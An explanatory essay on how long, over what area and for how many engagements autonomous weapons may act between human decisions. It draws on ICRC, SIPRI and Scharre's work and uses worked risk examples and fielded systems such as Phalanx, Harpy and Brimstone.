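# How long and how far an autonomous weapon may act without human intervention

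## What a decision cycle is and how its width is measured

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. Sea mines work this way, as do some rapid-fire guns that defend ships against missiles and some loitering munitions, which are expendable aircraft that carry a warhead and can wait over an area before they strike. Much of the public argument is about whether a machine should select targets at all. For the autonomous weapons that armed forces already own, a more practical question is how long, over how much ground and against how many targets they may act after activation before a person decides again.

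The definition above follows *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Governments negotiating in Geneva have worked on their own wording. *Activation* is the last human act the weapon needs before it can attack by itself, such as launching the munition, laying the mine or turning the gun to automatic. A *target profile* is the generalised pattern that triggers the weapon, such as a radar signal, or the shape, speed and heading of a type of military vehicle. The weapon's sensors measure heat, light, sound, weight or radio emissions, and the weapon strikes when the readings match the profile. An *engagement* is one application of force to one target.

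The person who activates such a weapon therefore chooses a kind of target, not a particular one. The ICRC points out that this person will probably not know which object will trigger the strike, or exactly when and where it will happen. An autonomous weapon does not need artificial intelligence, so a mine with a simple mechanical trigger qualifies. A drone that navigates by itself to a vehicle an operator has chosen does not qualify, even if its software is advanced, and neither does a program that only suggests targets to a staff officer.

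### Boyd's loop and the targeting cycle

A decision cycle is the sequence of sensing, judging, deciding and acting that ends in a use of force and then begins again. Military writers usually explain it with the observe, orient, decide, act (OODA) loop of John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a think-tank working paper (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015), describes an air-to-air engagement that follows this loop. A radar contact appears on the pilot's display (observe). The pilot weighs the contact's altitude, its speed, its response to an electronic identification signal and the general situation (orient), decides whether to attack (decide) and launches a missile (act). The launch changes the situation, and the pilot starts again. Most people take from Boyd the lesson that completing the loop faster than an opponent gives an advantage, and the online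 archive *Colonel John Boyd* puts this lesson first.

Boyd's own OODA loop was more than four steps in a row. Chet Richards, who turned Boyd's pencil draft of the loop into a computer graphic, describes its history in Slightly East of New's *Deconstructing The Essence of Winning and Losing* (2025). The phrase "OODA loop" appears by itself on only five of the 319 slides Boyd made before his last briefing, and he defined it on none of them. He finally defined it in that last briefing, which he finished in January 1996. Boyd wanted to know how people build up a stock of practices that they can carry out by intuition, and how they revise it when circumstances change. He worried most about the diagram's "orient" box, where new information meets previous experience.

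Orientation is also the step that changes most in an autonomous weapon. If the weapon uses a fixed target profile, engineers and commanders do the orienting before activation, when they decide what pattern will count as a target and where the weapon may look for it. The weapon then repeats the sensing, matching and striking, with no step for reassessing what a match means.

Boyd's loop describes one mind, or one crew. Armed forces also run a slower and more bureaucratic cycle, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) sets out for US forces in six phases:

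1. The commander sets objectives and gives guidance on targets.
2. Staff study possible targets and rank them.
3. Planners work out which weapons or other means would have the wanted effect.
4. The commander decides and assigns forces.
5. Units plan their missions in detail and carry them out.
6. Analysts assess the results, which feed the next round.

The phases can overlap, and the doctrine warns against reading them as a rigid sequence. Targets that planners know about in advance go through every phase, a process the doctrine calls deliberate targeting. For "dynamic" targets, which turn up during operations, usually within the current 24-hour period, forces run a short cycle inside the fifth phase. Italy, in a comment on NATO's targeting doctrine (2016), lists the steps of this cycle as find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess, and places positive identification of the target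 at "fix".

An autonomous weapon takes over the middle of that short cycle, roughly from "find" to "engage". People still set the objectives, choose the weapon and assess the damage afterwards, but they no longer identify the particular target before the weapon hits it. After one human decision to activate it, the weapon may run the short cycle several times or a great many times.

### The machine's speed and the interval between human decisions

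"Decision cycle" can mean two different lengths of time, and arguments about autonomous weapons often switch between them. The first is the time the machine needs to go from a sensor reading to a strike, which may be milliseconds. The second is the time between one human decision about using force and the next, which may be months. A sea mine's fuse reacts almost immediately when a ship passes, but someone may have last made a decision about the mine the previous season.

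Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, describe grading a machine's autonomy by how far it depends on people at each stage of Boyd's loop. The grade may differ from stage to stage. They list three factors that raise or lower a machine's autonomy: how often it needs an operator's input, how well it copes with an uncertain environment, and how responsive it is to the operational decisions a mission demands. Only the frequency of operator input concerns the interval between human decisions, since a machine can score high on the other two and still stop every few seconds to wait for a person.

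Keeping the two apart matters because the best-known military case for autonomy is about speed. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that had or were developing defensive systems that can engage incoming missiles, rockets or shells by themselves under human supervision. Armed forces let them do so because the attack is over before a person could approve each shot. This seems a good argument for autonomy, but only for the length of the attack. The speed of an incoming missile is no reason to let a different weapon search a coastline all afternoon. There may be other reasons to allow that, such as jammed communications or a shortage of operators, which Scharre and Horowitz mention among the general attractions of automation, but those reasons would have to be sufficient on their own.

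Machine speed still matters because it determines how many engagements fit between two human reviews. If a person reviews the situation once a minute, a gun that takes two seconds per engagement can complete thirty between reviews, while one that takes twenty seconds can complete three.

### Time, area and number of engagements

The *width* of a decision cycle is the time, area and number of engagements between one human decision on the use of force and the next. Time alone is therefore not enough to measure it.

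"Width" is shorthand, not a settled term. Most of the literature refers to limits on "duration, geographical scope and scale", or uses similar wording. The ICRC recommends limits on how long and over what area an autonomous weapon operates, and on the scale of its use, including the number of engagements it can undertake. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the ICRC, uses the phrase "temporal and spatial limits". Its preface describes the underlying worry that autonomy puts more distance "in time, space and understanding" between a human decision to use force and its consequences. Width covers time, space and the number of engagements, but not understanding, which depends on how predictable the weapon is and how well its users know it.

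Each measure needs a convention about where it starts and stops.

**Time** runs from activation until a person makes another decision about using force, or until the weapon is spent, recalled or switched off. Some weapons can also end this period themselves. Firlej and Taeihagh report that the US Department of Defense's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons required a weapon to stop or seek further human input if it could not complete an engagement as its operator intended.

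**Area** is the region in which the weapon may search and strike, and its boundary is the perimeter. For a gun fixed to a ship's deck, the range of its radar and ammunition sets the perimeter. For a flying munition, software may set the perimeter. If it doesn't, the munition's fuel does.

**Number of engagements** is the maximum the weapon may carry out before someone decides again. A magazine or single warhead already limits this number, and a commander can order a lower limit.

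All three measures are upper limits set when the weapon goes into action, not records of what happened. If a munition with nine hours of fuel finds a radar after ten minutes, the width was still nine hours, because that is what the person who launched it had agreed to. The three measures also can't be reduced to a single figure. A mine may wait for months in one spot and explode once, while a ship's gun may fire at many targets in under a minute without reaching past the horizon. Which of them has the wider cycle depends on which measure matters for the purpose.

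The sources treat width separately from whether a person can watch the weapon and call it back in the meantime. Boulanin and colleagues sort the means of human control into three groups. The first, the weapon's "parameters of use", includes limits on time, space and the type of target. The second, human–machine interaction, includes supervision and the ability to intervene. The third covers control of the environment, for example by fencing civilians out or using the weapon only where there are none. Two munitions that can each search the same hundred square kilometres of open sea for the same nine hours therefore have the same width, even if only one has a radio link to an operator. A third that searches a hundred square kilometres of city for nine hours also has that width, though it would be more dangerous.

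When a supervisor watches a weapon but does not intervene, it seems better to treat the decision cycle as continuing until a person gives an order, and to assess the value of the supervision separately. Scharre and Horowitz note that supervisors of defensive systems make no positive decision to engage a specific target, and that they may be unable to step in before a wrong engagement takes place. If an attentive operator's silence counted as a decision renewed at every moment, the cycle's width would shrink to almost zero, even when the operator had no time to object.

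The limits matter in law because the user must judge in advance whether the weapon's attacks will be lawful. Three rules of international humanitarian law, also called the law of war, apply directly to attacks. Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians and civilian objects from combatants and military objectives, and to attack only the latter. Proportionality forbids an attack that its planners expect to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Precautions require those who plan and carry out an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, minimize civilian harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. A person using an ordinary weapon applies these rules to a known target at a known time and place, but the user of an autonomous weapon must apply them at activation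 to whatever might trigger it, anywhere inside the perimeter, until its time runs out.

### In, on and out of the loop

Most discussions of human control use different terms, also based on the idea of a loop. In Scharre and Horowitz's version for weapons, a human is "in the loop" when the weapon engages only targets that a person has chosen. A human is "on the loop" when the weapon selects targets by itself but a person monitors it and can halt it. A human is "out of the loop" when the weapon selects targets by itself and nobody can monitor it or intervene.

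These labels record who picks the target and whether anyone can stop the weapon, but they don't specify how long it may act, over what area, or how many targets it may attack. A human is on the loop both for a gun that fires for ten seconds with a sailor at the controls and for a munition that searches for nine hours with an operator on a radio link. If the gun picks a wrong target, the sailor may be too late to save that one but still in time to save the next. The munition has only one warhead, so an order to stop is useless unless it arrives before the first mistake.

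The width of the decision cycle still affects how weapons are labelled. Scharre and Horowitz compare two weapons that home in on radars. The American HARM missile is in the air for about four and a half minutes, while the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition, can fly for at least 2.7 hours, about 36 times as long. They class homing missiles as "in the loop", although many cannot be called back after launch, and the Harpy as "out of the loop". The Harpy's sensor and algorithm need be no more sophisticated than a missile's. Technically, they write, loitering munitions differ from guided ones chiefly in flight time and the area they cover. A missile with a few minutes of fuel is wasted unless someone fires it at a radar already known to be there, whereas a munition with hours of fuel can search for one.

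So if engineers kept adding fuel to the missile, its users could at some point start launching it without a target in mind, and its classification would change, though not at any particular minute of flight time. Scharre and Horowitz would presumably reply that their definition depends on whether a person decided on the specific target, not on flight time, and that a short flight merely forces the person to do so. That is a fair defence of the definition, but it means that all weapons launched without a specific target get the same name, whether they search for twenty minutes or for a day.

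The paper rejects single "levels of autonomy", as a US Defense Science Board report had in 2012. It separates the human–machine relationship from the complexity of the machine and from the task the machine performs, noting that a mine and a toaster both run without a human in the loop. Near the end, it adds that an autonomous weapon confined to a limited area carries a different level of risk from one that can patrol a wide area. Width turns that distinction into a measurement that can be used alongside the labels.

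Width also doesn't measure how much judgment the operator exercises. Firlej and Taeihagh quote a US delegation to the Geneva talks on an operator who controls every aspect of a weapon but only presses a button by reflex to approve whatever strikes it recommends. The delegation said such a person exercises little if any judgment over the use of force. Yet this cycle is about as narrow as a cycle can be, with one human decision for every engagement.

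## How risk grows with time, area and the number of attacks

Limiting the time, area and number of attacks makes a weapon less effective. A munition that must stop searching after an hour will miss targets that it would have found in nine, and a gun that may fire only four times will let the fifth missile through. The case for accepting these limits rests largely on the harm a weapon can do when it goes wrong.

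### What a failing weapon can do before someone corrects it

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, examines the safety of autonomous weapons and sets aside law and ethics. He assumes a weapon that does its job lawfully under most conditions, and asks how much harm it could do if it failed, before a person could correct it. He calls this harm the weapon's "damage potential". It depends on the weapon's destructive power, what it attacks, the time between the start of the failure and its correction, how fast the weapon engages targets, how much ammunition it carries and its range. He uses "risk" to mean this damage combined with the probability of the failure.

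Much of that list describes width in other terms, since ammunition limits the number of engagements and reach limits the area. Time differs slightly, because Scharre measures it from when the weapon begins to fail, whereas width includes all the time since activation. The two periods are the same for a weapon that nobody can contact and that is launched with a fault already in its software.

His main example is a set of four weapons that attack radars. All four could use the same seeker and the same targeting software, so the differences come from how far each may act alone. Two are the HARM missile, with its flight of a few minutes, and the Harpy, which searches for hours. The other two are hypothetical drones that fire several missiles and return to base. One of them sends its operator the details of each target and waits for approval, and the other does not. Scharre then supposes that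 the software starts to take friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars:

- With HARM, the wrong object would have to lie in the seeker's view during the short time it is active, and the crew can stop firing more missiles.
- A Harpy has longer to come across a wrong object. Its operators can also stop launching more, but they may be unable to recall those already in the air.
- The drone that waits for approval may lose one missile to a bad match before its operator notices and halts the rest.
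- The drone that does not wait can go on attacking until it runs out of missiles, perhaps over eight to 24 hours and thousands of miles.

Scharre says that the Harpy has more damage potential than HARM. That seems slightly wrong by his own definition, because each carries one warhead and can hit at most one wrong target. The Harpy's longer flight increases the probability that it will hit a wrong target. The comparison between the two drones is clearer. Both may search the same region for the same time, but one has a narrow decision cycle because a person decides before every strike. Only the other can make a series of wrong attacks because of a single fault.

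Launching a munition such as the Harpy is already a decision to use force. But an armed force could send a recoverable drone on patrol during a crisis, before any fighting. If the drone is allowed to attack without human approval, an attack chosen by its software could in effect start a war before anyone has decided to use force.

A weapon with a low failure rate can still make many errors if it has many encounters. Scharre points out that a one in 10,000 chance of hitting friendly forces applies to each encounter. He cites the US Defense Science Board on the Patriot air-defence system, which had possible observations of friendly aircraft "in the millions" during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. At one in 10,000, every million encounters would produce a hundred wrong engagements. A wider cycle means more encounters for each human decision.

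Scharre concludes that the military need for an autonomous weapon would have to be quite high to justify the risk. Someone who cares only about average harm could disagree because, as Scharre allows, an autonomous weapon might fail less often than one under human control, and so could kill fewer of the wrong people over a whole war. He worries about the rare occasion when many weapons fail together. It is reasonable to worry about this separately, because fifty accidental deaths, terrible even when spread over a campaign, can also lose a battle or widen a war if they happen in one afternoon.

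### Counting wrong matches

The effect of each limit is easier to see with numbers. The ones that follow are invented for illustration and describe no real weapon.

A munition flies at 185 km/h, and its sensor covers a strip, or swath, 2 km wide. In nine hours it sweeps 2 × 185 × 9 = 3,330 km². Suppose there is one harmless lookalike per 100 km², such as a fishing boat with the outline of a patrol boat. Suppose also that each time the sensor scans a lookalike, there is a 1% chance that it falsely matches the target profile. The munition passes about 33 lookalikes, so the expected number of false matches is 0.33. If they occur independently, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.33), or 28%.

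If the munition is confined to 400 km² for the same nine hours, it encounters only four lookalikes but flies over each about eight times. Whether the smaller area reduces the risk depends on why the sensor errs. If the cause lies in the boat, so that the sensor either always mistakes a given boat for a target or never does, repeated passes add no risk and the expected number of mistaken boats is 4 × 0.01 = 0.04. If each look has an independent 1% chance of error, the expected number of errors stays at 0.33 because the munition still takes 33 looks, and only a time limit would reduce it.

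| Search | Looks at lookalikes | Expected wrong matches if the same object always fools the sensor | Expected wrong matches if each look errs independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine hours, no perimeter | 33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Nine hours within 400 km² | 33, at 4 objects | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| One hour within 400 km² | 3.7 | 0.037 | 0.037 |

Real sensors presumably fall somewhere between the two columns. Errors caused by glare, spray or an odd viewing angle may be gone by the next pass, but others recur. Scharre describes a study in which image-recognition networks labelled pictures that looked like static or wavy lines as animals or other objects, with more than 99.6% confidence. An object with a pattern like that would probably fool the same network every time. A tight perimeter also makes it practical to check the boats before launch, which the table leaves out. Someone can check four boats,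 but nobody is going to check 33 scattered over an area eight times as large.

The 28% figure also applies only if the munition meets no real target first. If there is instead one real target per 1,000 km² and the sensor recognises it 90% of the time, real matches outnumber false ones by nine to one. A munition with a single warhead then has about a 10% chance of using it on a lookalike, however long it flies. A long search is therefore most dangerous when the area contains no real targets. That is hard to rule out for a munition whose selling point is that users can launch it without knowing where the targets are.

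The false-match rate is probably the input a commander knows least about. Scharre recalls that when the physicist Richard Feynman investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, he found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. A disagreement that large would move the expected number of wrong matches in the nine-hour search from 0.33 to 0.00033, and nobody could settle it from a control station. But halving the flight time halves the expected number at either rate, which is a good reason to limit width even when the makers are confident about their sensor.

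A cap on the number of attacks matters most when the error rate turns out to be much higher than expected. With the numbers above, carrying only one warhead lowers the expected number of wrong strikes only from 0.33 to 0.28. But if a software fault makes the sensor match every lookalike, a weapon with enough ammunition will hit all 33, a weapon with a cap of four will hit four, and a single-warhead munition will hit one. The cap limits the number of wrong strikes however likely the fault is. It doesn't limit the harm from each strike, and one 2,000-pound bomb on the wrong building may be worse than several small warheads.

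A cap on each weapon also does not limit the total risk from a fleet. If twenty single-warhead munitions fly separate nine-hour searches like the first one, the expected number of wrong strikes is 5.7. If the munitions err independently, the chance that all twenty go wrong is about one in 100 billion. If one shared cause decides the outcome for all of them, that chance is 28%, although the average is still 5.7. This extreme case underlies Scharre's warning that identical weapons share their flaws, whereas thousands of people are very unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way. A cap meant to prevent a catastrophe therefore has to cover all weapons of the same type operating at once.

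### Assessments that go out of date

A weapon can match its target profile correctly and still hit something that its user no longer wants to hit, so the user's judgment at activation must remain correct until the strike. In a study for the Stockholm institute SIPRI, Boulanin and colleagues give the example of a house that stops being a military objective when the enemy troops using it leave. Civilians may also move in next to a target that is still lawful.

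Suppose that the scene around a target changes in a way that matters every six hours on average, and that a change is equally likely at any moment. The probability that the commander's assessment still holds after *t* hours is then e^(−*t*/6), which is 92% after half an hour and 22% after nine hours. If a munition is equally likely to strike at any point in those nine hours, the probability that the assessment still holds when it strikes is 52%.

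A larger area makes this worse for a weapon that can attack repeatedly. If it may strike at ten such sites, the commander's assessments of all ten must hold, and the chance that they still do after only half an hour is 43%.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that relevant changes come every six hours, and the right interval depends on the target. The study for SIPRI separates objects that are military by their nature, such as warships and incoming missiles, from objects such as a bridge, which become lawful targets only through the use someone makes of them. A warship's military nature does not change from one day to the next. If relevant changes come once a month instead of every six hours, the assessment has a 99% chance of still being valid after a nine-hour search.

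Changes in an area also don't happen at a constant rate. Markets open, shifts end and fishing fleets leave harbour at publicly known times. A nine-hour search over a town that starts at three in the morning lasts until noon, well into the working day. A planner who knows this should set the time limit by the town's schedule rather than the constant-rate formula, which sometimes means ending the search before people wake up.

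### What a supervisor can still stop

Supervision shortens the time between a failure and its correction but does not eliminate it. The intervention time is how long it takes for a supervisor to notice a fault and decide to stop the weapon, and for the stop order to take effect. If a weapon engages once every 10 seconds and the intervention time is 40 seconds, it completes four engagements before it stops, counting the one that revealed the fault. At one engagement every 5 seconds it completes eight, and at one every minute it completes only the first, which the supervisor could not have prevented.

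Scharre compares a person who approves each engagement to the circuit breakers that halt trading on a stock exchange when prices drop too fast. The breakers don't prevent the first loss, but they stop it from setting off the next. When the machine acts too fast for the person to keep up, though, he thinks supervision can be an illusion, like handing a steering wheel to an inattentive passenger in a self-driving car at motorway speed. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* treats fratricide that happens too fast for people to intervene as a reason for armed forces themselves to want a person involved.

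The risk also depends on the link between person and weapon. On a ship, the controls are wired to the gun, and a sailor can physically disable it. The link to a remote weapon may fail, and Scharre classifies designs by what the weapon may do then. A "fail-safe" weapon attacks only targets that people have already authorised. A "fail-dangerous" weapon may also use limited force to defend itself. A "fail-deadly" weapon carries on and picks new targets. If an enemy jams the link to a fail-deadly weapon, an intervention time of 40 seconds becomes however many hours of fuel are left, and the enemy can choose when to start jamming. Anyone who authorises such a weapon is in practice authorising it to act without intervention for those hours.

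Human supervision can also fail when a weapon is slow. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, points out that human attention is of little use both when a machine acts faster than anyone can react and when it crosses the deep ocean at a few knots and nothing happens for days. She proposes that people deliberate beforehand. They would study the system in simulations, slowed down for fast machines and sped up for slow ones, and then sign an "advance control directive" stating what the system may do. She takes the idea from the directives in which patients decide on medical treatment in case they can no longer speak for themselves.

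Signing a weapon's directive in advance would help with decisions that suffer from haste and leave a clear record of who had agreed to what. It would help less with assessments that go out of date. A patient's directive mostly concerns the patient's own wishes, which tend to be stable, but a weapon's directive depends on facts about a place, and the earlier someone signs it, the longer those facts have had to change.

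### Why armed forces want wider cycles

If wider cycles only added risk, nobody would build weapons that have them. Part of their appeal is that they save people, and research on civilian robots offers a way to calculate how many. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, describe a robot whose performance declines after its operator turns to something else. They set a minimum acceptable performance, and the time before the robot falls below it is its *neglect time*. The more effort an operator must put into each robot, and the sooner it needs attention again, the fewer robots that person can run. They call the number of robots the *fan-out*:

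fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

With a neglect time of 30 minutes and an interaction time of 2 minutes, one operator can run 16 machines. While one machine works unattended for half an hour, the operator can spend two minutes on each of the other 15 before returning to it. If the neglect time falls to 5 minutes, the same operator can run only three machines, and if it rises to an hour, 31. An armed force that is short of trained operators but has plenty of cheap aircraft therefore has a strong incentive to let each aircraft act for longer between human decisions. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) builds on the same measure to work out how an operator can use the time that a more autonomous robot frees up.

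A fan-out of 16 is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, first tried to measure neglect time by giving a simulated robot a random goal and timing it until it arrived or got stuck. The measured times were consistently too long. Videotapes showed that people redirected robots before they ran into trouble, or gave them short tasks because they did not trust them with long ones. Interaction time also varies. It includes choosing which robot needs help, remembering what that robot was doing, working out a solution and entering the command, and the first two steps take longer as the number of robots grows. If adding robots raises the interaction time from two minutes to four, the fan-out drops from 16 to 8.

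Staffing for safety leads to very different numbers. The study for SIPRI reports a formula by the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, in which the number of people equals the number of vehicles plus the number of payloads plus one safety officer. Sixteen aircraft with one payload each would need 33 people. The earlier formula estimates how many machines one person can keep busy, while this one estimates how many people it takes to notice when something goes wrong. A planner who uses the earlier formula to decide how many weapons one person may supervise assumes that nothing will go wrong with two of them at the same time.

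Another problem with applying neglect time to weapons is that their failures can be hard to notice. The simple robot in these papers stops when it hits a tree, so its failure is obvious and fairly harmless. Olsen and Goodrich warn that a robot can seem to be doing well, closing quickly on its goal, while heading into a dead end. A weapon that attacks the wrong vehicles may look equally productive. If its users measure performance by targets destroyed, they could calculate a long neglect time for a weapon that they should not have left alone even briefly.

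### An empty seabed and a crowded market

None of these numbers compares one place with another, and the main objection to judging weapons by width is that place matters far more. A month on an empty seabed may be safer than a minute in a market. The model is consistent with this. Suppose that one lookalike a year passes a weapon on the seabed, and that the false-match rate is again 1%. The expected number of wrong matches in a month is about 0.0008. If sixty lookalikes pass the same sensor in a minute at a market, the expected number in that minute is 0.6. That is 720 times the figure for the seabed, even though the month is 43,200 times as long as the minute.

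In robotics research, Olsen and Goodrich argue that adding thousands of rocks and trees over a larger area, at the same density, would not change a robot's neglect curve (how its performance declines without human attention), but crowding them closer together would. Scharre thinks armed forces could probably use autonomous weapons lawfully today against military vehicles where there are no civilians, such as undersea. The study for SIPRI concludes that how long and over what area a weapon may operate depends on the weapon and its surroundings, and that human supervision will probably be needed in all but the most static and predictable settings.

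The objection is right about comparisons between places, so no single number of hours would suit every weapon. Within one place, though, wider limits still increase the risk. If the weapon stays on the seabed for a year instead of a month, the expected number of wrong matches is twelve times as high. Scharre also makes his undersea example conditional on the weapon's operation being "sufficiently restricted in time and space".

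Calling the seabed empty is also an assessment made at activation. If the seabed stays empty for a year on average before a shipping route or fishing ground moves, the assessment has a 92% chance of still being correct after a month, the same as after half an hour at the site that changes every six hours. A mobile weapon can also leave the surroundings that made it safe. Devitt mentions that even unarmed underwater vehicles might damage a protected reef or stray into another state's waters. A perimeter keeps a mobile weapon in the place its commander assessed, and a time limit brings it back before the place has changed much. Much of what people call control over the surroundings works through these two limits.

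In the market, however, cutting the time limit from one minute to ten seconds still leaves an expected 0.1 wrong matches. A limit short enough to make the weapon acceptable would leave it no time to do anything useful.

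## Weapons in service that act for seconds, hours or months

Armed forces have so far used autonomous weapons mostly in places with few people. In *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) reviewed weapons that can find and attack targets by themselves, and found that most defend a ship, a base or a vehicle against incoming fire. Loitering munitions were the only offensive weapons they knew of with this ability, and people set the loitering time, the area and the category of target before launch. Boulanin and Verbruggen consider guided missiles a debatable case, although a few also pick their own target within an area.

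### Guns that fire at incoming missiles

The Phalanx is an American rapid-fire gun that serves as a ship's last defence against missiles. The crew switch it to automatic and can adjust the range of speeds at which it treats an object as a threat. The gun can fire at an object on the radar if the control system calculates that the object is coming closer, is on a path to hit the ship, and is moving at a speed within the set range. When several objects meet these conditions, close-in guns like this generally fire at the most imminent threat first.

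This target profile isn't specific to missiles, so an aircraft on the same course at a permitted speed would also match it. Some air-defence systems send out an electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer, but Boulanin and Verbruggen found this uncommon on close-in guns, and a missing answer doesn't prove that an aircraft is hostile. Crews of air-defence systems therefore generally load the flight paths of airliners and friendly aircraft during operations and use them to create zones where it is safe to fire.

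Each Phalanx engagement lasts seconds, but the decision cycle lasts as long as the crew leave the gun in automatic mode, which could be one attack or a whole watch. Public information about the rules of engagement is too scarce to compare systems, though Boulanin and Verbruggen assume that close-in guns normally run in a supervised automatic mode. The cycle is limited mainly in area, because the gun covers only the ship's immediate surroundings. Its target profile also excludes anything that is not heading for the ship. A supervisor can stop the gun at any time, and its ammunition limits how many targets it can engage.

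At sea, the Phalanx can fire at incoming projectiles and at surface craft such as fast attack boats. Users limit the land version, the Centurion, to incoming projectiles. Boulanin and Verbruggen think this is because the risk of collateral damage and of hitting the wrong target is higher on land.

Long-range air-defence missiles cover a far larger area. The Russian S-400 can reportedly engage more than 36 targets at once at distances of up to 250 km, a circle of about 196,000 km². Air-defence systems generally have one mode in which an operator approves every launch and another in which the system fires by itself under supervision. For missile defences such as the American Patriot, the choice of mode depends on the threat and how imminent it is. On ships with the American Aegis combat system, the fully automatic mode is only for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles.

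Waiting for an operator's approval delays a weapon's response. Britain's Rapier takes six seconds to launch a missile after detecting a target. An attacker flying at the speed of sound covers about 2 km in that time, and would cover another 1.7 km if an operator took five seconds to approve the launch.

### Protection systems on vehicles, and sentry guns

Active protection systems defend armoured vehicles against anti-tank missiles and rockets. A sensor detects the projectile, a computer evaluates its speed and path, and the system fires a small rocket or a blast of shot at it. The crew decide only whether to switch the system on. According to a report cited by Boulanin and Verbruggen, a system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the enemy fired it from at least 400 metres away, while a system that reacts in half a millisecond can stop one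 fired from 10 metres. Nobody can approve or veto a shot that quickly. If the system fires by mistake, the crew can shut it down to prevent further mistakes, but they cannot undo the first.

The perimeter is small, but it moves with the vehicle. If a crew switches the system on in open ground and then drives into a street, the weapon will be operating around people who were not nearby when it was activated. Many of these systems fire explosive rounds, and concern for nearby civilians and friendly troops was one reason the US military had not fielded any by 2017. Israel used its Trophy system in Gaza in 2014, reportedly without civilian casualties. On an uncrewed vehicle, Trophy reportedly shuts down if it loses contact with its operator, so an enemy who jammed the link would leave the vehicle unprotected but would not cause the weapon to operate without supervision.

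Robotic sentry guns work much like close-in guns but target people. Boulanin and Verbruggen found only three models, two from South Korea and one from Israel. The guns detect people mainly by heat and movement and cannot distinguish a civilian from a soldier. South Korea developed its two for possible use in the demilitarized zone on the border with the North, but the 1953 armistice prohibits weapons in the zone and neither gun has been deployed there.

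The maker of the Super aEgis II, a South Korean gun turret, claims that it can detect a person 3 km away by day and 2.2 km away at night. Because the turret turns through a full circle, it would cover 28 km² by day, though it may not be able to hit a person at 3 km. The designers originally meant the gun to do everything itself, from giving a spoken warning to firing. Prospective buyers reportedly feared mistakes and asked for safeguards, so the company added two modes. In one, an operator must enter a password and authorise the shot by hand. In the other, an operator supervises and can override the gun. The company, which is the only source for this claim and has a commercial interest in it, says that every user at the time had chosen the password mode. If that is true, the customers chose to limit the gun to one engagement per human decision.

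### Missiles that search an assigned area

Some weapons carry out several engagements in a very short flight over a small area. A sensor-fused weapon releases smaller munitions over a group of tanks, and each of them homes in on a vehicle. The ICRC counts such weapons as autonomous. Scharre and Horowitz class them as weapons with a human in the loop, because the flight is too short for a search over several kilometres and the person who launches the weapon must already know of a particular group of tanks. They disagree about whether choosing a group amounts to choosing the targets in it.

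The British Dual-Mode Brimstone missile can search an area for armoured vehicles. The operator assigns the attack area, must assess whether civilians or friendly forces are inside it, and sets limits such as the altitude and a minimum flight time, which presumably stops the missile from attacking too soon after launch. The missile flies to the area, searches with its radar and attacks a vehicle that matches the target profile. It can reportedly recognise buses, cars and buildings as invalid targets. Boulanin and Verbruggen warn that target-recognition software in general makes significantly more false detections in bad weather and against cluttered backgrounds, so the operator would also have to assess the weather and background.

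The Brimstone missile can choose its target after launch without human approval, or an operator can guide it with a laser. Each missile makes one engagement, but missiles fired together can coordinate to strike different vehicles or to strike in a set order. A single decision to fire twelve missiles could therefore lead to twelve engagements.

Brimstone also complicates the argument that short flights force people to choose a target. An operator who sends it to an area probably knows that there are tanks there, since the missile would otherwise be wasted, but doesn't need to know which one it will hit. Boulanin and Verbruggen compare Brimstone in this mode to a loitering munition. In 2017 they knew of no other guided munition in service that could select its own target.

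Operators of Norway's Naval Strike Missile turn photographs of ships into silhouettes and three-dimensional heat models, which the missile compares with what its infrared sensor detects. Its maker, Kongsberg, puts the probability of accidentally attacking a civilian ship at close to zero. Kongsberg has a commercial interest in a low estimate, and NASA's managers and engineers differed widely on estimates of this kind before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

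In the 1980s, the United States had a missile that could search for longer, the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile. Unlike the better-known land-attack Tomahawk, it was a loitering munition that searched a general area for ships. The United States removed it from its inventory in the 1990s, and Scharre and Horowitz do not say why.

The United States, Britain and Germany all later began work on loitering munitions that would attack without human approval, and cancelled them during development. Boulanin and Verbruggen blame technical problems, cost and, as a key reason, the controversy over automatic targeting. The US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to have a weapon that it could not control at all times. The Tomahawk, by contrast, had already entered service before it was removed. Similar concerns could explain its removal, but so could the end of the Cold War, which eliminated the main fleet it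 might have had to fight.

### Munitions that wait for a radar

In its 1982 war in Lebanon, Israel successfully attacked air defences with decoy drones and missiles that home in on radars. It later developed the Harpy, which can search for a radar by itself. The crew program a route or a set of coordinates and can give some types of radar priority over others. The munition flies to the area, switches on its seeker and searches. When it detects a radar that meets the criteria, it dives into the radar. It has one warhead, and the original version has no mode that lets an operator approve the attack.

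Radars are unusual targets because their operators can switch them off. A crew attacked by a missile that flies for four or five minutes may survive by switching off its radar until the missile has passed. A Harpy can wait for nine hours, and the crew cannot keep the radar off that long without giving up the air defence it is there to provide. The long wait therefore has military value even if the Harpy never hits anything, and shortening it for safety would remove much of the reason for using the weapon.

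If the munition does not find a priority target, it moves on to secondary ones, so the kind of object it attacks can depend on how long it has searched. A commander who considers only the priority targets has assessed only some of the possible attacks.

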